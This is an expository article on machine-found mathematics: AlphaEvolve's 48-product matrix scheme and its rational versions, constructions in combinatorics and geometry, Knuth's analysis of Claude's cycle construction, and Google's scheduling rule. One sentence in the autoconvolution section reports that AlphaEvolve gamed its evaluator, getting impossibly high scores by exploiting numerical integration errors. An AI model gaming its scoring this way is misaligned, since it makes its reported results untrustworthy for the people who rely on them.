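Each of the 48 terms in the original table has three matrices of 16 coefficients, so the table contains 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 numbers. The two seeds take 2 × 3 × 16 = 96 numbers and the four generators take 4 × 3 × 16 = 192. The new description therefore needs 288 numbers, one eighth of the original.

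This counts as a description because a reader can rebuild the whole scheme from it without the original table. But it is still long, and the choices behind it look arbitrary. Dumas and colleagues took the seeds from the known scheme and chose the generators "arbitrarily by inspection" to satisfy the relations they wanted. They write that the groups' structural origins "remain unclear".

Strassen's scheme also splits into two orbits, one with a single term and one with six. Grochow and Moore started from a triangle, whose symmetries force the form of the terms, and proved in a few lines that the seven terms add up to matrix multiplication. A similar argument for 48 terms would start with an object whose symmetries form this group and show why an orbit of 32 terms and one of 16 have the right sum. At present, the scheme is known to be correct because the terms AlphaEvolve's optimiser found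 pass the test, and the symmetries are only a description of those terms.

The same analysis helps less with AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, which uses 63 products instead of the previous 66. Dumas and colleagues work with a group of only four symmetries for this scheme. Applying them to one term gives at most four terms, so rebuilding all 63 takes at least 16 starting terms.

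### Removing the complex numbers

Complex coefficients are a serious drawback when the matrices contain ordinary real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, even with a well-known shortcut. If we apply the scheme recursively k times, it needs 3 × 48ᵏ real multiplications, compared with 49ᵏ for Strassen's method. The complex scheme needs fewer multiplications only from k = 54, when the matrices would have more than 10³² rows.

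Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that makes all the coefficients rational, meaning whole numbers or fractions. Because of the symmetries, testing a candidate doesn't require checking all 48 terms. If it makes the two seeds and the four generators rational, then everything built from them is rational too.

The result is valid in any system of numbers in which one can divide by 2. A short term of the rational scheme multiplies

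(−a₁₃ + a₂₃ + a₃₃ + a₄₃) by (b₁₂ + b₃₂)

and adds half the result to two entries of the answer and subtracts it from two others. The longest terms combine 8 entries of the first matrix with all 16 of the second, and they contribute to all 16 entries of the answer. So the rational version is much more useful than the original without being noticeably easier to understand.

Moran, Schwartz and Yuan say in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) that the change of coordinates came partly from educated guesses. Their own method, which needs no guessing, takes any scheme with complex coefficients and either produces an equivalent rational scheme or proves that none exists, although they haven't ruled out that it fails in some unusual cases.

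For each term, they multiply its three coefficient matrices to get a single matrix M. A change of coordinates turns M into XMX⁻¹, where X is the same for every term. Suppose the new matrix is rational. Replacing i by −i throughout then leaves it unchanged, so

XMX⁻¹ = X̄ M̄ X̄⁻¹,

where the bar stands for that replacement. If we write S for X̄⁻¹X, this becomes SM = M̄S. The matrix S must satisfy this equation for all terms at once, as well as S̄S = I, where I is the identity matrix. The equations SM = M̄S are linear, so ordinary algebra finds all their solutions. If no solution meets both conditions, there is no rational version. If there is one, it leads to a suitable X through further linear equations, and the same procedure gives the other two matrices that define the change of coordinates.

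Two diagonal 2×2 matrices show how the test can succeed or fail. A change of coordinates turns the matrix with diagonal entries i and −i into the matrix of a quarter turn, whose entries are rational. The matrix with i in both diagonal places has no rational equivalent, because its trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is 2i, and a change of coordinates never alters the trace.

The equations have one solution, apart from scaling, for AlphaEvolve's scheme, and it leads to rational coefficients. They have no solution for Kaporin's scheme, which therefore requires complex numbers. The two schemes are inequivalent, because a change of coordinates connecting them would give Kaporin's scheme a rational version too.

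Moran and colleagues also asked whether AlphaEvolve's scheme has a version with only whole numbers. If it did, every M, and every product of several Ms, would have a whole-number trace. Each M does have trace 1 or 2, but for some pairs of terms, the product of their two matrices has trace 1/2. No change of coordinates can remove that fraction, so every equivalent version of the scheme needs a division by 2.

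AlphaEvolve's scheme requires dividing by 2, which is impossible in arithmetic modulo 2 because 2 equals 0 there. The scheme therefore fails in the arithmetic for which AlphaTensor designed its 47 products. AlphaTensor's scheme has no counterpart with whole-number coefficients in ordinary arithmetic. Explaining one scheme may therefore do little to explain the other.

### One scheme among infinitely many

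Unlike the seven-product schemes for 2×2 matrices, the 48-product schemes aren't all equivalent. Besides Kaporin's scheme, Li, Wang and Hu discovered an infinite family. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) describes this family as a parameterisation of the scheme by Dumas and colleagues. The family's coefficients contain a number t, and every value of t except 0 gives a correct scheme. Infinitely many of these schemes are inequivalent.

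Agarwal, an independent researcher, checked the whole family at once by computing the usual 4,096 sums with t left as a symbol. The family generalises AlphaEvolve's scheme only in a limited sense, because the new correct schemes it provides are all for the same size of matrix and have the same number of products. An explanation based only on the symmetries of one member is also less satisfying given this family, because a full explanation should show why the terms can vary with t and still add up correctly.

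Agarwal found another regularity. In every member of the family, the 48 terms fall into 16 groups of three. Within each group, any one of the three combinations of entries of the first matrix can be computed from the other two. One such group is easy to find in the rational scheme of Dumas and colleagues:

- (−a₁₃ + a₂₃ + a₃₃ + a₄₃)(b₁₂ + b₃₂)
- (−a₁₁ − a₂₁ + a₃₁ − a₄₁)(b₁₁ + b₃₁)
- (a₁₁ + a₂₁ − a₃₁ + a₄₁ + a₁₃ − a₂₃ − a₃₃ − a₄₃)(b₁₂ − b₃₁)

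The third combination of a's is minus the sum of the first two. The b's don't follow the same pattern, so the relation doesn't save a product. The first two terms have rank 1 and the third has rank 2, so the relation connects the two orbits. This connection could be a clue to where the scheme comes from, but Agarwal uses it only as a step towards measuring how rigid the scheme is.

### How far away is a shorter scheme?

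One way to look for a 47-product scheme is to replace a few terms of a 48-product scheme with one fewer. Agarwal's main result is that in the family member with t = 2, no set of 12 or fewer terms can be replaced by a smaller set. Shortening this scheme, even with complex coefficients, would therefore require changing at least 13 of its 48 terms.

This is hard to prove because there are almost 70 billion cases, one for each way to choose 12 terms from 48. Agarwal handles most of them in bulk with algebraic criteria and the rest with exact computer calculations. The preprint dates from September 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to check it.

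The limit of 12 is exact, at least for replacements of equal length. Agarwal gives a set of 12 terms that another 12 can replace, which leads to a different 48-product scheme. No set of 11 or fewer terms can be replaced by an equal number of different terms, let alone by fewer.

Random walks in the flip graph are a poor way to explore these schemes, partly because a flip needs two terms that share a factor, and Agarwal verified that no two terms in the family do. A walk therefore can't use a flip to move between such a scheme and another 48-product scheme. It would have to add a product first, as some newer search programs do.

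Agarwal applied similar methods to the 49-product scheme produced by using Strassen's scheme twice. Every 48-product scheme lacks at least nine of those 49 terms, whatever coordinates it is written in. In AlphaDev's sorting routine, people only had to explain why one instruction was unnecessary. Comparing a 48-product scheme with the 49-product one can't isolate such a small change, so an explanation has to deal with many terms at once.

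None of this proves that 48 is the minimum. The 13-term result applies to schemes near one member of the family, and a 47-product scheme might have nothing in common with that member. Agarwal makes the same point and claims no new lower bound for 4×4 matrices.

### Faster and more accurate versions

Much of the other work since 2025 has used changes of coordinates to make the scheme more practical. These keep the number of products at 48 but can reduce the additions, subtractions and scalings needed to form the combinations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. The last column gives the leading constant. Multiplying this constant by n to the power 2.7925 (or 2.8074 for Strassen's method) gives an estimate of the total number of operations for n×n matrices.

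| Version | Products | Other operations | Leading constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rational version | 48 | 315 | 10.84 |
| Version with the fewest non-zero coefficients | 48 | 230 | 8.19 |
| Version with the fewest operations | 48 | 204 | 7.38 |
| Strassen's method used twice, as improved by Winograd and others | 49 | 156 | 5.73 |

Strassen's method still has the smaller constant, so the 48-product scheme, with one fewer product, is faster only for very large matrices. If we compare the leading terms alone, the first rational version overtakes Strassen's method when n is about 4 × 10¹⁸, and the version with 204 other operations overtakes it when n is about 24 million. Converting the matrices to a special form beforehand lowers the 48-product scheme's constant to 5.67, but it also lowers Strassen's to 5.

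*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives another version, chosen from equivalent schemes so that rounding errors grow slowly with the matrix size n. By one measure, its error bound grows as n to the power 2.335, compared with 2.628 for the first rational version and 2.772 for Strassen's method. By the measure that most earlier studies use, Strassen's method remains slightly better.

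These improvements depend on knowing which changes of coordinates keep a scheme correct, which de Groote had worked out by 1978. The improvements start from the 48 terms as given, and people have made good use of the scheme without knowing why it exists.

### Who is supposed to explain it?

Zhao and colleagues argue that AlphaEvolve and similar systems automate discovery but leave explanation "entirely to humans". This is true of the 48-product scheme. AlphaEvolve returned coefficients, and people found the seeds, the rational version and the limits on shorter schemes. The scheme is still within human understanding, since people could describe it compactly and prove general facts about it. Explanation can also be slow, and people took decades to find a derivation of Strassen's much smaller scheme.

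Zhao and colleagues propose to automate the explanation as well. Their system, ResearchEVO, evolves an algorithm, then searches the scientific literature, runs experiments and writes a paper that connects the algorithm to existing theory. They tested it on correcting errors in quantum computers and on training neural networks to solve physics equations. They report that in both cases the evolved algorithms contained mechanisms that people could interpret and that the system could connect to theory in the literature. The 48-product scheme would be a harder test, because specialists don't know where its symmetries come from and the literature may not contain the idea needed to explain them.

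Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI, has raised the worry that finding a 47-product scheme might bring no insight. The history of the 48-product scheme partly supports this worry, since a numerical search could return another table that passes the test but from which mathematicians learn little else. But even an unexplained 47-product scheme could be compared with the 48-product ones, and people have learned most readily from machine-found results when they had several related examples.

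No one appears to have found a scheme with fewer than 48 products yet, except in arithmetic modulo 2. The comparison of faster versions, dated 5 October 2026, still lists 48 as the lowest known count for any number system that allows division by 2.

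## 2025 to 2026: machine-found constructions in combinatorics and geometry

Mathematicians have given AlphaEvolve many problems besides matrix multiplication. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report on 67 of them. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. People soon understood some of the new constructions but have not yet explained others, which are known only as lists of numbers that pass a test.

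The researchers used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In *search mode*, each evolved program is itself a search procedure, like the optimiser that found the 48-product scheme. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. The researchers used this mode when they wanted a good construction, whether or not anyone could interpret it. In *generalizer mode*, each program has to produce a construction for any size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. This is harder, but it led to some of the results the researchers found most exciting.

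### Step heights without a rule

AlphaEvolve worked in search mode on a problem about functions that are never negative and are zero outside an interval of length 1/2. The *autoconvolution* of such a function f is the function whose value at t is the integral of f(x)f(t − x) over all x. The aim is to minimize the ratio of the autoconvolution's highest value to the square of the area under f. The lowest possible ratio matters for the study of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

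The search uses step functions, which are constant on each of n equal pieces of the interval. If the heights are h₁, …, hₙ, the ratio is

2n × (largest Sₖ) / (h₁ + … + hₙ)²,

where Sₖ adds up all products hᵢhⱼ with i + j = k. With three steps of heights 8, 4 and 3, the sums are

- S₂ = 8 × 8 = 64
- S₃ = 8 × 4 + 4 × 8 = 64
- S₄ = 8 × 3 + 4 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 64
- S₅ = 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24
- S₆ = 3 × 3 = 9

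The ratio is 6 × 64/15², or about 1.71. Three equal heights would give 2.

Each height is the previous one multiplied by 1/2, then by 3/4, then by 5/6, and so on, so the next height in the list is 2.5. This rule keeps the first n sums equal, which avoids a single high peak. As n grows, the ratio approaches π/2, or about 1.5708, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible value.

The conjecture was wrong, since a numerical search over functions with only ten steps can beat π/2. AlphaEvolve lowered the record from 1.50992 to 1.5053, then to 1.5040 and 1.5032. Anyone can check these values by computing the sums, but Georgiev and colleagues describe the functions as highly irregular. For a related inequality, AlphaEvolve returned a function with 50,000 steps that they found difficult even to plot.

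There are good reasons not to expect such a list of heights to follow a rule. The score depends only on the highest sum, and each height enters n of the sums, so the search trades many small changes against each other. The number of steps was chosen for the search and has no special meaning for the problem. AlphaEvolve's function also isn't the best one. A June 2026 copy of *A curated collection of optimization constants*, which warns readers to check the sources it cites, lists a better ratio, 1.502862. Even if the best function follows a rule, an approximation to it may not show the rule.

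Step functions at least make the result easy to check. In an early experiment on a similar inequality, the researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function. It kept finding irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator's numerical integration.

### Spheres and hexagons

The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is 6, since six coins fit around a coin of the same size. A list of the directions from the centre of the central sphere to the centres of the others specifies an arrangement, and the spheres don't overlap as long as any two directions are at least 60° apart.

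The kissing number in eight dimensions is 240. The arrangement that achieves it consists of the 112 vectors with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and six zeros, together with the 128 vectors whose entries are all 1/2 or −1/2 with an even number of minus signs. A reader can rebuild the arrangement from this description and check the angles by hand.

In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record in the study. The maximum is unknown, but it is at most 868. The output is 593 directions with 11 coordinates each, or 6,523 numbers. The evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, and the search reduced the total to less than 10⁻²⁰. A mathematical argument then proves the result correct by showing that an exact arrangement exists close to the approximate one. The study doesn't identify a pattern in the directions or explain why the number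 is 593. If some of the spheres have room to move, as Georgiev and colleagues suggest can happen, their exact coordinates mean very little.

AlphaEvolve also packed 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into a larger one with sides of about 3.931, and 12 into one with sides of about 3.942. Both improved on the best known results. A picture of 11 hexagons is much easier to take in than 6,523 coordinates. Johann Schellhorn analysed and refined both packings, and pointed out that, surprisingly, AlphaEvolve's final construction was not completely symmetric. The search can stop before it removes such irregularities, so a person looking for structure in an output may have to correct it first.

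### A Kakeya set that anyone can verify

Generalizer mode gave much more readable results for *Kakeya sets*. The setting is arithmetic modulo a prime p, where numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again. Three coordinates give a space of p³ points. A line consists of the p points reached from a starting point by repeatedly adding the same step, which is the line's direction. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to find one with as few points as possible.

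One of AlphaEvolve's constructions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let g = (p − 1)/4. The main part of the set contains every point (x, y, z) for which the two numbers

y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z

are both squares modulo p. About half of all numbers are squares, so about a quarter of the points qualify.

It takes only school algebra to show that this part contains a line in the direction (1, b, c), whatever b and c are. The points on such a line have the form (t, u + bt, v + ct), where t varies and we may choose u and v. On this line, the first of the two numbers becomes

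t² + (b + c)t + (u + v + g).

If u + v + g equals (b + c)²/4, this is the square of t + (b + c)/2, so it is a square for every t. Likewise, the second number is always a square if u − v + g equals (b − c)²/4. These two simple equations for u and v always have a solution.

For example, let p = 5, so that g = 1 and the squares are 0, 1 and 4. For the direction (1, 1, 0) the equations give u = 3 and v = 0, and the line consists of

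(0,3,0), (1,4,0), (2,0,0), (3,1,0), (4,2,0).

Since z = 0 on this line, both numbers equal y + x² + 1, which takes the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4.

The remaining directions have 0 as their first coordinate. Two more small pieces in the plane x = 0 cover them, and one of these pieces uses the same trick with squares. The complete set has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, or 53 out of 125 when p = 5.

People can follow this construction for every suitable prime, and they could have made the argument before any search. The advance is small, since the best earlier construction had the same two leading terms, p³/4 and 7p²/8, and AlphaEvolve's version improves only the later terms. In four dimensions, after simple changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's construction matches the earlier one outside a three-dimensional part of the space, although the researchers hadn't explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper containing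 the earlier construction. The resemblance to known work probably made these outputs easier to understand, as it did with AlphaDev's sorting routine.

Other AI systems produced part of the explanation. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve's programs to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, and asked for a formula for the size of each set. They compared its formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they also used AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In the four-dimensional case, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, which explains why the size of the set has no simple exact formula. AlphaProof couldn't handle this proof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

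### From eight surfaces to a theorem

A *Nikodym set* meets a stronger requirement. For every point in the space, it must contain a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. The known examples leave out only a small fraction of the space, so the problem is to remove as many points as possible. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also co-authored the study of 67 problems, describes in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025) how AlphaEvolve's answer led him to a new theorem.

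In three dimensions, with q values for each coordinate, AlphaEvolve removed eight surfaces, one for each nonzero integer i from −4 to 4. Each surface consists of the points (x, y, xⁱy) with x and y nonzero. This is about q² points per surface, so the numerical evidence suggested that one could remove about 8q² points.

Deep Think replaced the 4 with a number that can grow with q. It estimated that one could then remove about 2q² log q points (log is the natural logarithm), but its own output conceded that the argument wasn't rigorous. Tao reports that a person who inspected the argument noticed that the surfaces weren't needed at all, because removing points at random works just as well. Suppose we remove each point with probability c log q/q. A line through a given point has q − 1 other points, and all of them survive with probability

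(1 − c log q/q)^(q−1), or roughly 1/q^c.

About q² lines pass through each point, so if c is slightly less than 2, we can expect some of these lines to survive. A short calculation proves this for all points at once. With this choice of c, about 2q² log q points are gone.

The surfaces were still useful, because Deep Think's estimate shows which kind to choose. A typical line misses a surface of degree D about as often as a random shuffle of D cards leaves no card in its original place. That probability is 1/2 for two cards, 1/3 for three and 3/8 for four, and it approaches about 0.37 as D grows. Surfaces of degree 2 therefore miss the most lines, so one can remove more of these surfaces. After one removes k of them, a fraction 1/2ᵏ of the lines remains untouched. With q² lines through each point, k can be almost 2 log q/log 2, so one should be able to remove about 2.89q² log q points.

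Deep Think then identified a flaw. If a point lies on one of the removed surfaces, most lines through it meet that surface a second time, so hardly any line through the point avoids the other removed points. Tao fixed this by putting some points back at random and repairing the few remaining failures individually. He then proved that one can remove about (1/log 2 + 1)q² log q points, or 2.44q² log q. The theorem covers every dimension from three upwards when q is odd. The constant 2.89 remains a conjecture.

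This is one of the clearest examples of generalisation in the record. People produced the final proof, but Tao writes that the explorations and heuristics from the AI systems were instrumental in finding it. The theorem doesn't use AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces. They were useful because their formula contained a visible 4, so one could ask what happens when that number changes. The 6,523 coordinates of the sphere arrangement provide no similar starting point for generalisation.

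Using the same approach in two dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction and Deep Think verified it. The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer recognised it as a special case of an older construction.

### Sums and differences

Some machine-found constructions lost their importance before anyone explained them, such as a set of 54,265 integers that AlphaEvolve found for a problem about sums and differences.

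For a set U of whole numbers that includes 0, count how many different sums and how many different differences its elements produce. Let M be the largest element. Any such set gives a lower bound for a constant that measures how far differences can outgrow sums:

1 + log(number of differences/number of sums) / log(2M + 1).

The set {0, 1, 3} has six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (every integer from −3 to 3). Differences outnumber sums because a + b equals b + a, whereas a − b and b − a are different. These counts give a bound of about 1.079.

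A good set needs many differences but a small largest element. In 2007, Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa took lists of m whole numbers that add up to at most L and turned each list into a single number by treating its entries as digits. For example, the lists (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) give the set {0, 1, 3} in base 3, with the first entry as the units digit. Digits must never carry over when two numbers are added, and one entry could be as large as L, so they needed a base of about 2L. Their best set, after further adjustment, gave a bound of 1.14465. AlphaEvolve raised this to 1.1479 with a set of 2,003 integers and then to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265.

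Eight days after the announcement, *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)* (Gerbicz, 2025) presented a bound of 1.173050. Gerbicz allows only list entries up to some small limit B. This loses little, because the entries of a list add up to at most L and so average at most L/m. The base can then shrink to 2B + 1, which makes M much smaller.

With m = 80, L = 64 and B = 5, the base falls from about 128 to 11. This gives a bound of 1.162997, already better than AlphaEvolve's, and the computer search for these values took less than a second. The final bound uses m = 81,411 and L = 65,536, which give a set with more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ elements. The set is too large to write down, but Gerbicz has exact formulas for the number of sums and differences.

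Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, calculated that the bound approaches 1.173077 as m and L grow without limit. Of the values of B that Zheng tried, B = 5 gave the best bound. By June 2026, the collection of optimization constants listed a higher bound of 1.1740744.

Gerbicz and Zheng both start from the 2007 construction and don't analyse the integers AlphaEvolve found, so people have surpassed its result without explaining it. AlphaEvolve may still have helped by showing that the old bound could be beaten, as AlphaTensor did for Kauers and Moosbauer.

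A neighbouring problem in the study reverses the roles and asks for many sums and few differences. Here Georgiev and colleagues print the set that AlphaEvolve found, which has 309 integers:

- all 271 integers from −159 to 111
- −161 and 113, just outside this block
- 35 scattered integers from 185 to 386, starting with 185, 192, 199, 202, 206, 224
- −434

Much of this makes sense on inspection. Two scattered integers differ by at most 201, and the block already supplies every difference up to 270, so these pairs add no new differences. However, the sums of two scattered integers go up to 772, and most of those above 497 are new. The integer −434 is the mirror image of 386 about the middle of the block, so it has the same differences from the block as 386 but adds many new sums. The set has 1,367 sums and 1,163 differences.

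But the 35 scattered integers are only partly explained. They are included because their sums fill almost every gap up to 772, and nothing suggests why these 35 are better than others that would do the same. The set also turned out to be far from the best. It scores 1.1219 on the scale used for this problem, compared with 1.0598 for the previous record. *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, a collection of proofs in Lean, gives an explicit family of sets whose scores come arbitrarily close to 2 and proves that no set reaches 2.

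### Claude's cycles

In February 2026, a general-purpose language model found a construction that a person then explained in full. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had been working for several weeks on a problem for his book series *The Art of Computer Programming*. Knuth (2026) recounts in *Claude's Cycles* that his friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

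The problem concerns a grid of m³ points (i, j, k), where each coordinate runs from 0 to m − 1. Each point has three moves, which add 1 to i, j or k, and a coordinate that goes past m − 1 returns to 0. The task is to find three closed tours that each visit every point once and together use every move exactly once. Knuth had solved m = 3, and Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but neither had a rule for all m.

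Claude wrote and ran test programs, which Knuth counts as 31 explorations. It tried simple formulas, exhaustive search and simulated annealing (SA), a method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it proceeds. Annealing found solutions for particular values of m but no general rule. After the 25th exploration, the session's log contained the note "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

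Claude had earlier sorted the points by s, the remainder of i + j + k after division by m, which goes up by 1 with every move. When it re-examined a solution that annealing had already found, it noticed that the choice of moves for each value of s depended on only one coordinate. This led to a general rule about an hour after the session began. The table shows which coordinate each tour, labelled A, B or C, increases.

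| Situation | Tour A | Tour B | Tour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 and j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 and j < m − 1 | k | j | i |
| s between 0 and m − 1, and i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| s between 0 and m − 1, and i < m − 1 | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 and i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 and i > 0 | j | k | i |

Every row contains i, j and k once each, so the tours never use the same move. Stappers tested the rule for all odd m from 3 to 101 and it always worked. Knuth then proved that it works for every odd m from 3 upward.

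The proof for tour A starts from the fact that i changes only when s = 0 and j = m − 1. The tour therefore goes through the grid one layer at a time, where a layer is the set of m² points with the same i. The remaining step is to show that the tour visits every point in a layer before leaving it.

In the layer i = 0, the tour takes m moves to get from one point with s = 0 to the next. According to the table, it increases k once at s = 0, then j on each of the next m − 2 moves, then k once more. Each round therefore lowers j by 2, because j wraps around after m steps. The tour enters the layer with j = m − 1 and leaves when it reaches s = 0 with j = m − 1 again. If m is odd, going down in steps of 2 takes j through all m values before it returns to m − 1. The tour thus visits every point of the layer with s = 0, and likewise every point with any other s.

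If m is even, j returns to m − 1 after half as many rounds, and tour A exits the layer with half its points unvisited. In the other layers j changes by 1 per round, which works for every m. A reader of the proof therefore knows what the rule does, why it works, and exactly where and why it fails.

Knuth also studied all rules of the same kind as Claude's, in which the moves depend only on whether i, j and s equal 0, m − 1 or something in between. He showed that the case m = 3 determines whether such a rule works for every odd m. Exactly 760 of them do. He looked at several of these but didn't find one nicer than Claude's. A later note on his website, *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, gives another solution in which the moves depend only on s and on whether j is 0 or m − 1.

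In terms of the four levels, people have checked, described and generalised this construction. It is less clear whether they have derived it, because the proof confirms a known rule but doesn't show why such a rule should exist. Claude did less well on even values of m, finding solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule. Stappers stopped when Claude could no longer write and run its test programs correctly.

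### Why some outputs were readable

The understood constructions in this section mostly use whole numbers and come as families, while the unexplained ones mostly consist of decimals for a single size. Having a family seems to matter more for explaining a construction than the type of number. Georgiev and colleagues describe another problem, the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, in which the output is a table of probabilities for a pair of random numbers. AlphaEvolve first used search mode to improve one bound from 1.61226 to 1.668, which explained little. The researchers then asked for a program that could handle hundreds of versions of the problem. The resulting tables resembled bell curves for every version, and the researchers used this shape to prove how the constant behaves for an infinite family of versions. The data were still decimals, but people now had many related examples to compare.

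Asking for a program that works at every size makes a readable result more likely but doesn't guarantee one. For the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves, most of the programs placed points by a simple rule and then adjusted them numerically. This adjustment made it hard for the researchers to say how the programs would behave as the number of electrons grows.

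They also tried a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The goal is to cover an n×n grid with the fewest rectangular tiles while leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. The researchers told AlphaEvolve to find a method for all n but scored it only when n was a perfect square. It found optimal tilings for all those sizes. Some of its programs built the tiling directly, but others, in the researchers' words, "stumbled upon a solution that works". For other values of n, one such program's tilings were only sometimes optimal. A good score at many sizes is therefore weak evidence that a program contains a general idea, especially if all the sizes have something in common.

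Giving AlphaEvolve less data sometimes helped. When the researchers wanted a readable program that worked for many sizes n, they gave AlphaEvolve the best earlier solutions only for small n. They suggest that this encourages more fundamental ideas. One plausible reason is that the program can't store a long list of special cases that AlphaEvolve was never given.

Symmetry can make a construction easier to find as well as easier to understand. Earlier searches for points in a 64×64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle had stopped at 110 points. Drawing on people's descriptions of those earlier solutions, the researchers told AlphaEvolve that good solutions probably had nearly fourfold symmetry and most of their points near the edge. This helped it find a solution with 112 points after a few days.

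### When an AI system explains the construction

Deep Think, AlphaProof and Claude each did work in these cases that people had to do themselves for AlphaTensor's schemes. In a few runs, AlphaEvolve's own language model also supplied an argument. For one test, the researchers took the classic puzzle of how far a stack of n blocks can lean over the edge of a table and disguised it as a scoring function on a list of numbers. Along with its program, the language model wrote a derivation of the rule for placing each block and identified the pattern as half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, the textbook answer. This is a real explanation, but the language model had very likely seen the puzzle before.

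A problem about sums and products shows more clearly how useful such explanations are. The aim was to find a set of N numbers modulo a prime p, with N about the square root of p, that has few distinct pairwise sums and products. In known constructions, the larger of the two counts is about N^(3/2). For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets for which it was slightly smaller, which could have meant that an exponent below 3/2 was possible.

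The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, which worked out how it built the sets. The program started with Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi with whole a and b. It kept those that are not too large and whose size has only small prime factors, then converted them to numbers modulo p. From this description, the researchers recognised that the construction was similar to one Erdős and Szemerédi had used for ordinary integers. They concluded that the apparent improvement came from the modest size of the sets and from minor features of the Gaussian integers, and that it would disappear for very large p. The evaluator had measured every set correctly, but only the explanation showed that its scores could not be reliably extrapolated to larger sizes.

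## 2025 to 2026: AlphaEvolve's kernels, scheduling rule and circuit change

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own data centres and chips. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system, reports four such results but includes the code for only one. Unlike a mathematician who wants credit for a construction, Google can benefit from faster code without publishing it.

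| Task | What AlphaEvolve edited | Reported gain | Code printed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | a scoring rule | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | yes |
| Multiplying matrices to train Gemini | a rule for choosing tile sizes | 23% average speed-up, 1% less training time | no |
| Attention on GPUs | compiler output | 32% speed-up, and 15% for the surrounding code | no |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | a circuit description | unnecessary bits removed, no figure given | no |

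### A scheduling rule in one line of algebra

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centres, assigns each incoming job to a machine. Each job needs both processor capacity (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no further job can use them, and that capacity is stranded. Assigning jobs to machines is a version of bin packing in which every item has two sizes.

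AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using. For each machine with enough room, let c be the fraction of its free CPU that the job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. The new rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives.

Novikov and colleagues print the rule next to a coloured map of its scores and don't discuss the terms, but their effects follow from simple algebra. The ratio m/c equals the job's memory per CPU divided by the machine's free memory per CPU. When the two match, m/c + c/m is at its minimum, 2, and it grows as they move apart. These two terms therefore favour machines where the job will use up both resources at the same rate, so that neither runs out long before the other. The terms c + m favour machines with plenty of both resources left.

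Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 CPUs, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 4 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.25 |
| 2 CPUs, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 2 CPUs, 32 GB | 1 | 0.25 | −5.5 |

The last machine ranks worst, as it should, because the job would use all its CPUs and strand 24 GB of memory. The fourth machine's rank is more puzzling. The job would use all of that machine's CPUs and memory, yet it ranks below the third machine, which doesn't match the job's proportions.

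So a person could have derived the balancing terms before any search, but the preference for emptier machines and the equal weight of all four terms need a further explanation. That explanation may be the mix of jobs Google runs, since Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, but they don't identify which features of those workloads matter. Herrmann and Pallez answered a similar question about FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics by running experiments, but an outsider would need Google's job data to do the same here. The white paper also omits the old rule, so readers can't compare the two rules to find the one difference that matters, as they could with AlphaDev's sorting routine.

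Even so, a reader can learn a lot from the printed code. In it, c and m are labelled "residuals", although they measure what the job would take rather than what would remain. The code would also divide by zero for a job that needed no CPU or no memory.

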